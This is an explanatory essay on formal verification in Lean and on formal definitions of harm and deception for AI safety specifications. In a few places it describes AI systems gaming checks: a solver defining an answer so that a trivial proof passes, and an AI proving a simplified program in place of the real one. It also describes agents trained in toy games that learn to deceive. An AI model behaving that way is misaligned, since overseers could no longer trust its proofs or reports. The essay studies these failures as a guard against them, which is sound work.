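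The third criterion guards against a theorem that has the right name and the wrong content. Suppose a library redefined `riemannZeta` as a function that always returns 1. It would have no zeros, so the line `theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis` would be easy to prove and would look just like the real one. A tool described in Lean's *Comparator* detects this in several steps:

- Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file that contains the statement, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof would go. The challenge for the Riemann hypothesis imported only Mathlib.
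- Comparator compiles the challenge and the submitted solution separately, each in a sandbox, and exports both as plain data.
- It collects every definition that the statement uses, every definition that those definitions use, and so on down. All of them must be the same in the challenge and the solution.
- It lists the axioms (unproved assumptions) behind the proof and rejects any that the challenge does not permit.
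- It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel.

Comparing the definitions would expose the fake zeta function, and listing the axioms would expose a library that assumed the hypothesis. Sutherland found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. A separate program, a mode of Breitner's checker con-leche, repeated the comparison of statements and also found a match.

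Several checkers accepted the proof itself, including con-leche and con-ron. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof that con-leche is sound assumes that set theory is consistent, and that it does not cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust has a different compiler, so a compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both checkers.

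These precautions guard against a faulty proof, but not against a formal statement that fails to express what was meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists human error or misleading presentation in the challenge file among the risks that remain after the strictest available check.

### Statements that came with the release

The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had also proved a generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, and for this the release contained its own statements, which people had to read afresh. One of them, in simplified notation, is:

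```
DirichletLZerosOnLine :=
  for every Dirichlet character χ and complex number s,
  if 0 < s.re and s.re < 1 and L(χ, s) = 0
  then s.re = 1/2
```

A Dirichlet character χ gives each whole number a complex value. The values repeat every N numbers, and χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n) for all m and n. Its L-function is the sum of χ(n)/n^s over all positive whole numbers n, extended beyond the region where the sum converges. According to the statement, every zero of the L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part one half.

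Changing `0 < s.re` to `0 ≤ s.re` looks harmless. But let N be 2, and let χ be 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones. The L-function is then the zeta sum without its even terms. Those terms add up to 2^(−s) ζ(s), so

L(χ, s) = (1 − 2^(−s)) ζ(s)

The factor in brackets is zero at s = 0 and at equal steps of about 9.06i up and down the imaginary axis. These zeros have real part 0, so the changed statement is false. Artificial Wasteland reports these zeros and adds that a zero at s = 0 remains even in the version for primitive characters, those that do not come from a smaller N. Deleting the clause altogether also lets in the trivial zeros, because for N = 1 the L-function is the zeta function.

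A mistake in the other direction would be harder to notice, because only a reader could catch it. If the statement had covered only characters with real values, it would still be true and the checkers would still accept its proof, but it would leave out most of the functions mathematicians wanted to know about. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains why the formal statements express the intended hypotheses and provides machine checks of all five theorems.

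On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines and word-for-word the same statements. The two versions use different releases of Mathlib, so the same words could mean different things if the library's definitions have changed. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland compared the two and found the top-level definitions identical but some lower ones different, and that nobody had formally checked that they are equivalent. Rubinstein ran the newer version through comparator and six checkers, which all accepted it, but this compares the proof with a challenge built on the same Mathlib, so it doesn't show that the statements mean the same thing in both versions.

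The statements in the release come to about twenty lines, because Mathlib already contained L-functions and characters. Other theorems require far more reading. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. A shared formal vocabulary saves time largely because people don't have to check such lines.

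### Specifications for software

Most programs have no body of accepted theorems behind them. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. Lahiri regards validating these specifications as the central bottleneck, since there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Only the user knows what they intended, so a program can at best collect indirect evidence about it.

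Examples can provide some of the evidence that a specification matches what its author meant. Each test pairs an input with a correct output, and a specification is sound for a set of tests if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, a program alters the outputs to make them wrong and calculates the fraction that the specification rejects.

In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and to appear only once. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". The table shows whether it accepts each of several outputs for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

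| Output | Correct? | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification was another that demanded too little, since a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Altered outputs exposed the flaw, which human readers had missed. The correction changes one symbol, replacing "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" with "if and only if". The method's success depends on the choice of wrong outputs, and Lahiri notes that they should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

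TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, shows the user examples while an AI model is writing code. It selects inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs. If the user wants a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might show the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2, for the user to accept or reject. Rejecting it rules out every program that keeps duplicates, without the user writing any formal language. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the method only requires people to judge single cases, which is easier than writing a definition. For a rule about deception, users would also have to agree with each other about the cases.

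Another approach starts from existing tests. A property-based test states a general rule, for instance that a sorting function returns the same elements in order, and a tool tries the rule on many random inputs. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected such tests from public Python code and had AI agents translate them into Lean. The British funder ARIA paid for the work. The agents translated 2,623 of 7,413 distinct tests (35%) into 9,415 Lean specifications, often producing several for the same test. The project's web page, Galois' *FVSpec*, gives an older count of 11,039 tests.

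Dougherty and colleagues scored each translation by how much of the original's structure it kept, such as parameters, types and assertions. The median score was 0.65 out of 1. In 41% of the specifications, the function under test was only a stub, with a name and a type but no working code, so a theorem about it establishes little about the real program. When the agents could not work out a function's return type, they used a type with only one possible value, which made the theorem true whatever the program did. A filter removed these meaningless statements.

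The faithfulness score did not catch a subtler failure. One Python program stores public alerts under a reference made up of the sender, an identifier and the time. A new alert with an existing reference overwrites the old one, and a cancellation deletes the alert. The agent had not seen this code, and it modelled the store in Lean as a list that only grows, with alerts that have no content. The resulting theorem is that adding alerts one by one to an empty list gives back the same alerts. This theorem is true and has a faithfulness score of 0.75, but it misstates the property that the engineer tested. Giving both versions two alerts with the same reference would show the difference, because the program keeps one and the Lean model keeps two.

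The score did not reveal the problem, partly because it gives full marks for dependencies (the other code a function uses) when the tool finds none, as it did for 40.3% of the specifications. Dougherty and colleagues then tested three AI models on samples of the theorems. On average, the models proved or disproved 70% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones. These figures measure how well the models find proofs, not how much of the original software is correct, since a proof of the alert theorem would count as a success.

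Experienced proof engineers conclude that AI-written formal code can be as sloppy as any other code AI writes. An AI system that has to verify a complicated program may write a simpler version in Lean and prove that correct, leaving out the parts that contained the bugs. A proof may also assume that the program finishes, which makes it useless if the danger is an endless loop. Adding detail about the compiler, the chip or the physical surroundings makes the formal statement more realistic, but also longer and harder to review.

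Descriptions in ordinary language can also fail to match the formal statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Xena's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all of the files, but thirteen sentences on the site overstated what the files proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of those 290, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but readers who hear that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

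### When an AI system writes both the definition and the proof

AI systems can now write definitions faster than people can read them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists a project at Meta that translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into formal code. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every such group belongs to a known family or is one of 26 exceptions. The definitions needed to state the theorem take about 5,600 lines in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the formal statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

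A proof of the theorem is evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If the library had defined one exceptional group wrongly, the genuine group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would probably be false and so impossible to prove. But if an entry on the list were so loosely defined that every group fitted it, the theorem would be trivial. The proof alone cannot rule this out, so somebody still has to inspect the definitions or test them in another way.

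The risk is greater when the system that has to find the proof also chooses the definitions, because an easier definition makes the proof easier. Loeffler and Stoll warned that an AI system might exploit an oversight in a formal conjecture and prove a "superficially similar but much easier statement". Lean's documentation for comparator gives an example in which a solver must prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to some answer, and is meant to define that answer as true or false. The solver instead defines it as "the Riemann hypothesis" and proves that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which passes every automatic check. The documentation therefore requires a further verifier, possibly a human, whenever a solver supplies definitions.

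However, definitions that appear only inside a proof can't cause this problem. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare Anthropic's proof with the papers it draws on, and found that many intermediate definitions and results differ from the published ones. The final theorem uses only Mathlib's definitions, so these differences affect what a reader can learn from the proof but not whether the theorem is true. The same holds for the 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis. An AI system can write its own intermediate definitions, provided that someone else has defined the terms in the statement.

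In a theorem that an assistant never deceives its user, `Deceives` would be one of those terms. An AI system could still help define it by drafting versions, searching for counterexamples and proving expected consequences for people to judge. Claude has already found dozens of errors in CLEVER's expert-written specifications for short programs. But two copies of the same model may misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between Mathlib's definition and an Euler product that mathematicians had known for centuries.

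## Formal definitions of harm

Loeffler and Stoll tested their zeta function against facts that mathematicians already accepted. Nobody has theorems about harm, but philosophers have collected stories in which most readers agree about who harmed whom, and definitions can be tested against these. Most proposed definitions have failed. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) offer one precise enough for a proof assistant. They reject the philosopher Bradley's verdict that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) had proposed another definition a few months earlier, in *Counterfactual harm*. Both definitions treat harm as something an action or event causes, so they need a mathematical account of causes.

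### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations that says how each variable depends on others. Some variables are background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest. A drug trial can serve as a small example. `T` is 1 if a patient takes the drug, `Y` is 1 if the patient recovers, and the background variable `E` is 1 for the half of patients who have a certain gene. Here are two possible equations for `Y`:

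| Model | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No-effect model | Y = E | Patients with the gene recover, and the drug does nothing |
| Reversal model | Y = E if T = 1, and Y = 1 − E if T = 0 | Patients with the gene recover only with the drug, and the others only without it |

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In both models, half of the patients recover if everyone takes the drug, and half recover if nobody does. A randomised trial measures only these two rates, so no such trial, however large, could tell the models apart.

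A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened to the same patient if something had been different. Suppose a patient took the drug and died. Three steps give the outcome without the drug:

1. Use the observation to work out the background. In both models, a death after taking the drug means that E = 0.
2. Intervene to set T to 0.
3. Recompute Y with the same background. The result is 0 in the no-effect model and 1 in the reversal model.

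Without the drug, the patient would have lived in the reversal model but died in the no-effect model. If an observation fits several background values, the counterfactual outcome has a probability instead of a single value.

### Loss against a default action

Many philosophers hold that an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula by comparing the action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. Write a for the action, ā for the default action, y for the actual outcome and U for the utility, a number that measures how good the result is for the person. The harm is

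h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}

where Y_ā is the outcome that would have followed the default action, and the sum runs over its possible values y\*. The full version also takes account of circumstances such as the patient's medical history. Because of the maximum with zero, only losses count, and a chance of being better off cannot cancel them. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

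The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. The causal model has three independent background factors: half of the patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. A patient on Treatment 1 dies only if they are resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 0.8.

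If recovery has utility 1, death has utility 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the share of patients who die but would have lived untreated. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because robust patients recover whether or not they take it. With Treatment 2, the patients harmed are those who are both robust and allergic, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
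|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both rows, which is also the improvement over the untreated recovery rate of 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility always exceeds the default's by exactly its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments, and it will accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit. To make the agent avoid such trades, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how averse to harm the agent should be. With λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

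Harm aversion differs from the standard risk aversion used in finance. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which also multiplies any loss. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, never makes the $10 trade. It either rescales the investment or, if it is averse enough, cancels it, because its objective penalises market swings that it did not cause. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the $10 trade, which leaves Alice better off whatever the market does.

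Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An agent that maximises the penalised utility will not choose such an action in any environment. Some objectives, such as those learned from human feedback, score only actions and their actual outcomes. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, some change in the environment makes a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change.

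This theorem proves that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. For an agent that maximises the person's true expected utility, the theorem applies only to ties, because the agent would already have chosen any alternative with higher expected utility. A drawback of the penalised objective is that the agent needs the right causal model of the new environment. In the drug trial, the agent could not determine from any amount of trial data whether the no-effect model or the reversal model was right.

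### Causing an outcome below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility d, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. They also replace the simple counterfactual with actual causation, an account of when one particular event caused another. Let X be the variable for the event, x its actual value and x′ an alternative. Then X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause of outcome o rather than o′ under three conditions:

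- **AC1.** X = x and o both happened.
- **AC2.** If X had been x′, and some set of other variables had kept the values they actually had, the outcome would have been o′.
- **AC3.** The cause has no superfluous parts.

When the set in AC2 is empty, the condition is the "but for" test, that the outcome would have been different without the event. Keeping other variables fixed can reveal causes that this test misses.

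The event X = x harms a person if some alternative x′ satisfies two further conditions:

- **H1.** The utility of the actual outcome o is below d.
- **H2.** X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than some outcome o′ with a higher utility.

A third condition separates strict harm from harm:

- **H3.** Switching to x′, with nothing else kept fixed, would have left the person at least as well off.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the amount of harm as the actual utility's shortfall from either the default utility d or the utility of the alternative outcome o′, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, the amount of harm is the largest shortfall.

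### A second cause waiting to act

In Bradley's example of this problem, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. Most people still think the heart attack harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues write `H` for the heart attack, `C` for the cannonball's arrival, `S` for death from the heart attack, `K` for death from the cannonball and `D` for death:

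```
S = H
K = C and not S
D = S or K
```

In the story, H, C, S and D are true and K is false. Setting H to false makes K true, so Batman still dies. But AC2 allows K to be held at its actual value, false, while H is set to false, and Batman then lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if d is the utility of being alive.

Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring harm along selected causal paths. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have. They block the path by which Alice's theft prevents Eve's and find that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers can tailor the result if they are free to choose the paths.

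Richens and colleagues reply that no single formula can give the right verdict in every case. They give two stories with the same equations. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Many people would say that the first thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. Measuring the direct path gives the right answer for the thief, while measuring all paths gives the right answer for the shooter. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, if d is the utility of being left alone, both acts count as harm but not strict harm.

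Keeping variables fixed can also cause an act to be classified as harm when most people would not consider it harmful. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning within range of two enemy marksmen. The first will shoot the soldier if an officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot if the officer doesn't. The officer doesn't attempt a rescue, and the soldier dies. A rescue could not have succeeded, but AC2 allows the modeller to assume that the officer attempts one and the first marksman still doesn't shoot. The soldier then survives, so the officer's inaction counts as harm, and even as strict harm.

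An autonomous car raises the same problem. Its rules allow its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but it detects a stationary car too late for that, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. If the model lets the car only hit the fence or do nothing, and the default is that Bob is uninjured, Beckers and colleagues' definition gives harm but not strict harm. Bob says that he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if the car had alerted him at once. If the model includes this option and Bob is right, the verdict becomes strict harm. The definition shows exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, but the verdict depends on whether Bob could have steered clear in time.

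### Failing to give a gift

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both definitions can produce this result. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is to keep the clubs, which Batman did, so Robin loses nothing relative to the default. For Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is that of having no clubs, so H1 fails.

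Changing the default can change whether an act counts as harm. If Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, every season, Robin could reasonably expect them, so not giving them to him would count as harm. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one. The equations and utilities are the same in both places, so any difference in the verdict comes from the default.

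A default utility and default actions can lead to different conclusions about who did harm when there are two agents. In a case from Richens and colleagues, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving one to Bob, and Eve then robs Bob, whom she would have left alone if he had been holding a club. Eve harmed Bob, so the default utility must be higher than the utility of being robbed. But Alice's decision then also satisfies H1, and it satisfies H2 because the gift would have prevented the robbery. With default actions, Alice's default can be to keep her clubs and Eve's can be to leave Bob alone, so only Eve harms him.

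Measuring harm against a default action raises another problem. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero, which Beckers and colleagues consider plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the right thing to do. They say that the baseline for judging whether the drug harmed the patient should be no treatment.

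### Harm spread over many people

Five patients will each die without a different organ, and a healthy passer-by named Billy has all five. Killing Billy to save them would maximise the number of survivors. Beckers and colleagues avoid recommending this by taking each person's current state of health as the default, so that harvesting the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. This reasoning works only if the default for the five patients is their present terminal illness. If it were survival, leaving Billy alone would harm all five. However, the same paper uses being cured as the default for sick patients in its two-treatment example.

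If the default action is to leave Billy alone, taking his organs has a benefit of five lives and a harm of one under Richens and colleagues' formula. An agent that subtracts λ times the harm from the net gain of four lives spares Billy only if λ is greater than 4. With ten patients waiting, λ would have to be greater than 9.

Summing harms across people causes trouble in the other direction too. The philosopher Norcross compares one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and five million people who each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Norcross argues that most people hold a circular ranking, in which the death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are worse than the risks, and the risks are worse than the death. Beckers and colleagues point out that the risk differs between the comparisons. People compare the headaches with the risk of driving to buy medicine, which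 they treat as nearly zero, and the death with the risk from a poisonous gas, a risk they exaggerate. Weighting each probability before adding up the harms reproduces both judgements.

It is doubtful that a safety specification should copy these weights. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. Beckers and colleagues also suggest a penalty for policies that concentrate harm on a group. It applies if the average harm in any group the modeller has listed in advance exceeds the population's average by a set margin. Somebody still has to choose the groups, the margin and the size of the penalty.

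### The inputs that each definition needs

The premise that safety claims lack formal definitions is thus only partly true of harm. Two definitions exist, but people can't use them to decide whether something counts as harm until somebody supplies the inputs.

| Input | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Default | An action | A utility |
| Alternatives compared | The default action only | Every alternative in the model |
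| Utility | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user |
| Causal model | Equations and background probabilities | Equations and the actual background, plus probabilities for expected harm |
| Several causes | The user chooses the paths | The definition tries every set of fixed variables |

In a formal vocabulary, the two would be separate functions with most of their arguments still to fill in:

```
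HarmVsAction  (model) (utility) (defaultAction)  (action)
HarmVsUtility (model) (utility) (defaultUtility) (event)
```

The choice of inputs can change the figures considerably. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 1 then harms the patients who die on it but would have survived on Treatment 2, or 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Treatment 2 harms all 20% of patients who die from it. By the same reasoning, giving no treatment harms 46%. If the default action in Richens and colleagues' definition is to give no treatment, the figures are 0% for Treatment 1, 10% for Treatment 2 and 0% for no treatment. Beckers and colleagues find the 0% for no treatment unacceptable, because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues find it odd to say that Treatment 1 harms patients when it never does worse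 than no treatment.

The causal model is the hardest input to check. Statisticians have criticised counterfactual harm because trials reveal how many patients recover under each treatment but not which ones would have recovered under both. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add a problem that arises with three treatments. Their invented tuberculosis example ranks six outcomes from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6):

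| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

In one example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches treatment whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will end up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two thirds of patients do worse on them than with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which can't produce such a cycle. In this example, the average utility is 3.5 for all three options.

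The circle arises because each comparison uses a new default and ignores the size of the losses. The formula of Richens and colleagues accounts for that size, and a user who keeps one default for all the options gets a consistent ranking. But a developer who measures each version of an AI system against the previous one would be changing the default every time.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) reports that two other critics, Dawid and Senn, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". The paper gives axioms under which decisions based on counterfactual utilities are coherent, and argues that statisticians should not dictate what decision-makers value. The axioms address the charge of incoherence, but they don't supply the missing information about individual patients.

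### Use in training, monitoring and verification

Researchers have started to apply both definitions to AI systems. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a harm rate, the proportion of people in a given situation who do worse under an action that is better on average. Training that takes this rate into account avoids policies that help most people by making many others worse off. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that narrow a person's options, and so can harm someone who would have chosen correctly alone. The data determine the average harm exactly under one assumption about how people respond, but only give bounds on it under another.

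*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the loss-only formula to an AI system's internal model of the world. Observers can't see this model, but the paper proves that they can use the system's behaviour to bound how much harm it expects its decisions to cause. A monitor could therefore roughly estimate this expected harm without examining the system's internals.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses actual causation to explain failures in an autonomous-car system. The calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of sets of variables to keep fixed grows exponentially, and Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event caused harm is as hard as deciding actual causation. They expect practical models to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues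 doubt this because even a simple model of drug doses has continuous variables. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) reduces the computation by writing the three causal conditions as a logical formula and giving simplified versions of the model to automated solvers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* connects this work to formal guarantees in an appendix. It calls a causal definition with a default utility "an appealing starting point" and suggests that a specification could set a bound on harm, which a verifier would check against the world model. The world model would need to be causal and get counterfactuals right, which a simulator can fail to do and still predict outcomes.

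### Whether harm can be completely specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can capture harm completely. The argument uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a quantity is, and mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. O is the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I is the information in the specification. Young's central theorem is

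I(O; I) < H(O)

where H(O) is the entropy of the true classification and I(O; I) is the mutual information. If it is correct, the specification always leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful.

The first premise of the proof sketch is that O is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. The second is that a perfect specification would determine O completely. These premises do contradict each other, but the first already assumes the conclusion. Information theory only guarantees that I(O; I) is at most H(O), and the two are equal whenever the specification classifies every situation correctly. An engineer's judgement that a motor must never run in both directions at once is external to the Lean file, yet `Safe` classifies every pair of outputs exactly as the engineer would.

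Young's point about meaning is stronger. People use "harm" for physical injury, emotional distress and economic loss, and they weigh these differently. Young measures this ambiguity with a "semantic entropy", which is zero only when everyone means the same thing. Young labels the further claims as conjectures, including the claim that no formal system can guarantee alignment with an ambiguous concept. Young also proposes to estimate H(O) from how much people disagree when they label cases. But if they disagree because they mean different things by "harm", there is no single true classification O for a specification to miss. The long disputes over defaults are better evidence that a complete and agreed definition is far off than the theorem is.

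A safety guarantee may not need an accurate definition of harm, provided that the specification forbids everything harmful. For example, if one of four equally likely situations is harmful, a rule might forbid that one and one harmless one. The true classification has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, of which the rule supplies only 0.31. This is a poor specification by Young's measure, which divides the second number by the first, but a system that obeys the rule never causes the harm. However, a conservative specification like this also forbids harmless and useful actions. In medicine, forbidding too much can itself cause deaths, and a specification that takes doing nothing as its baseline, an option in ARIA's programme, would not count those deaths as harm.

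People can also specify only part of what they fear. For an autonomous car, a specification might be

P_M(the car hits a pedestrian during a trip, given π) ≤ 1/10,000,000

A bound on a single outcome, such as deaths, needs only a clear description of that outcome and a world model that predicts how often it happens, not a default or a theory of harm. Because it needs no counterfactuals, the no-effect and reversal models of the drug trial would give the same answer, but a bound on deaths also could not distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2. Outcomes that nobody has listed remain unrestricted.

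## Formal definitions of deception

On the traditional philosophical definition, a deceiver intentionally gives someone a belief that is false and that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. A falling rock can therefore harm someone but can't deceive them, because it has no beliefs or aims. Dictionary definitions require only causing a false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), many philosophers find this too broad. It would count a friend who sincerely but wrongly says that there is no talk on Friday as a deceiver, and even a lamp that makes a white object look red.

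Deception doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. A householder can deceive a thief by packing a suitcase so that the thief expects an empty house. But deception does have to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but not a deception.

Anyone who wants to write this in a proof assistant must first define four things:

- **Belief**, for both the deceiver and the target.
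- **Falsity**, which requires a world model that contains the relevant facts.
- **Causing a belief**, as opposed to finding it already there.
- **Intention**, which separates deception from accidents.

Philosophers also disagree about details that a formal definition has to settle. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Some philosophers say that Michael deceived Gertrude, although he never believed the bridge was unsafe. Some also count it as deception to keep a person in a false belief that they would otherwise have given up. Few would call it deception to change someone's belief by operating on their brain, so perhaps a deceiver has to work through evidence.

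### Deception in a causal game

Ward, Toni and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). The definition uses structural causal games, which are structural causal models with added variables for the agents' decisions and utilities. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its decision from what it observes. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund implemented the definition in a program and tested it on two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023).

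Both belief and intention depend only on how an agent would behave:

- An agent believes a statement φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false.
- An agent intends to cause an outcome if it would have been content with another policy, had that outcome been certain anyway.

In simplified notation, S deceives T about φ under these conditions:

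```
Deceives S T φ :=
  S intentionally causes T's decision
  and (Believes T φ) and φ is false
  and not (Believes S φ)
```

In the main example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which, but T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

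If S always defends, T's best policy is to attack only when S retreats, since a defending S is strong nine times out of ten. The alternative for S is the honest policy of retreating when weak. The payoffs make the comparison simple:

| Policy of S | Points if strong | Points if weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if T were certain not to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

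S therefore always defends. When S happens to be weak, this counts as deception, for the following reasons:

1. T doesn't attack, just as if it had observed that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. T therefore believes that S is strong, which is false.
2. If T were certain not to attack, S would do better with the honest policy, because 3.0 is more than 2.9. S therefore always defends in order to prevent an attack.
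3. S would defend whether it observed strength or weakness, so it does not count as believing that it is strong.

By the same test, S also doesn't believe that it is weak, even though it has observed that it is. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent that ignores a fact from one that doesn't know it. The definition of deception still works because it requires only that S not believe φ. For the same reason, Michael counts as a deceiver, provided that he was trying to influence what Gertrude did.

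Sahbane and colleagues trained agents to play this game and a second one, in which S sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to T, who bets on what S saw. S gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten S gains more if T bets on the next number. With no safeguard, S learned to deceive in both games. Removing the influence of S's decision on T during training made S honest in the first game, but in the second it left S with no way to gain, and S learned nothing. A "shield", which accepted a better policy only if a program detected no deception in it, produced the best honest policy in both games.

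The program checks every possible setting of the game, which is easy with two or six settings but probably impossible for a real conversation. Each game also has a single round, and T's policy never changes.

The definition also has a gap, because it requires S to cause T's decision but not T's false belief. Suppose a doctor gives a patient accurate figures about a drug to persuade the patient to take it. The doctor doesn't know that the patient thinks the drug is herbal and would refuse it if they knew it wasn't. The doctor still counts as deceiving the patient, because the doctor intentionally caused the decision and doesn't believe the drug is herbal. An assistant could likewise count as deceiving a user without changing the user's beliefs.

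### Separating reasons from side effects

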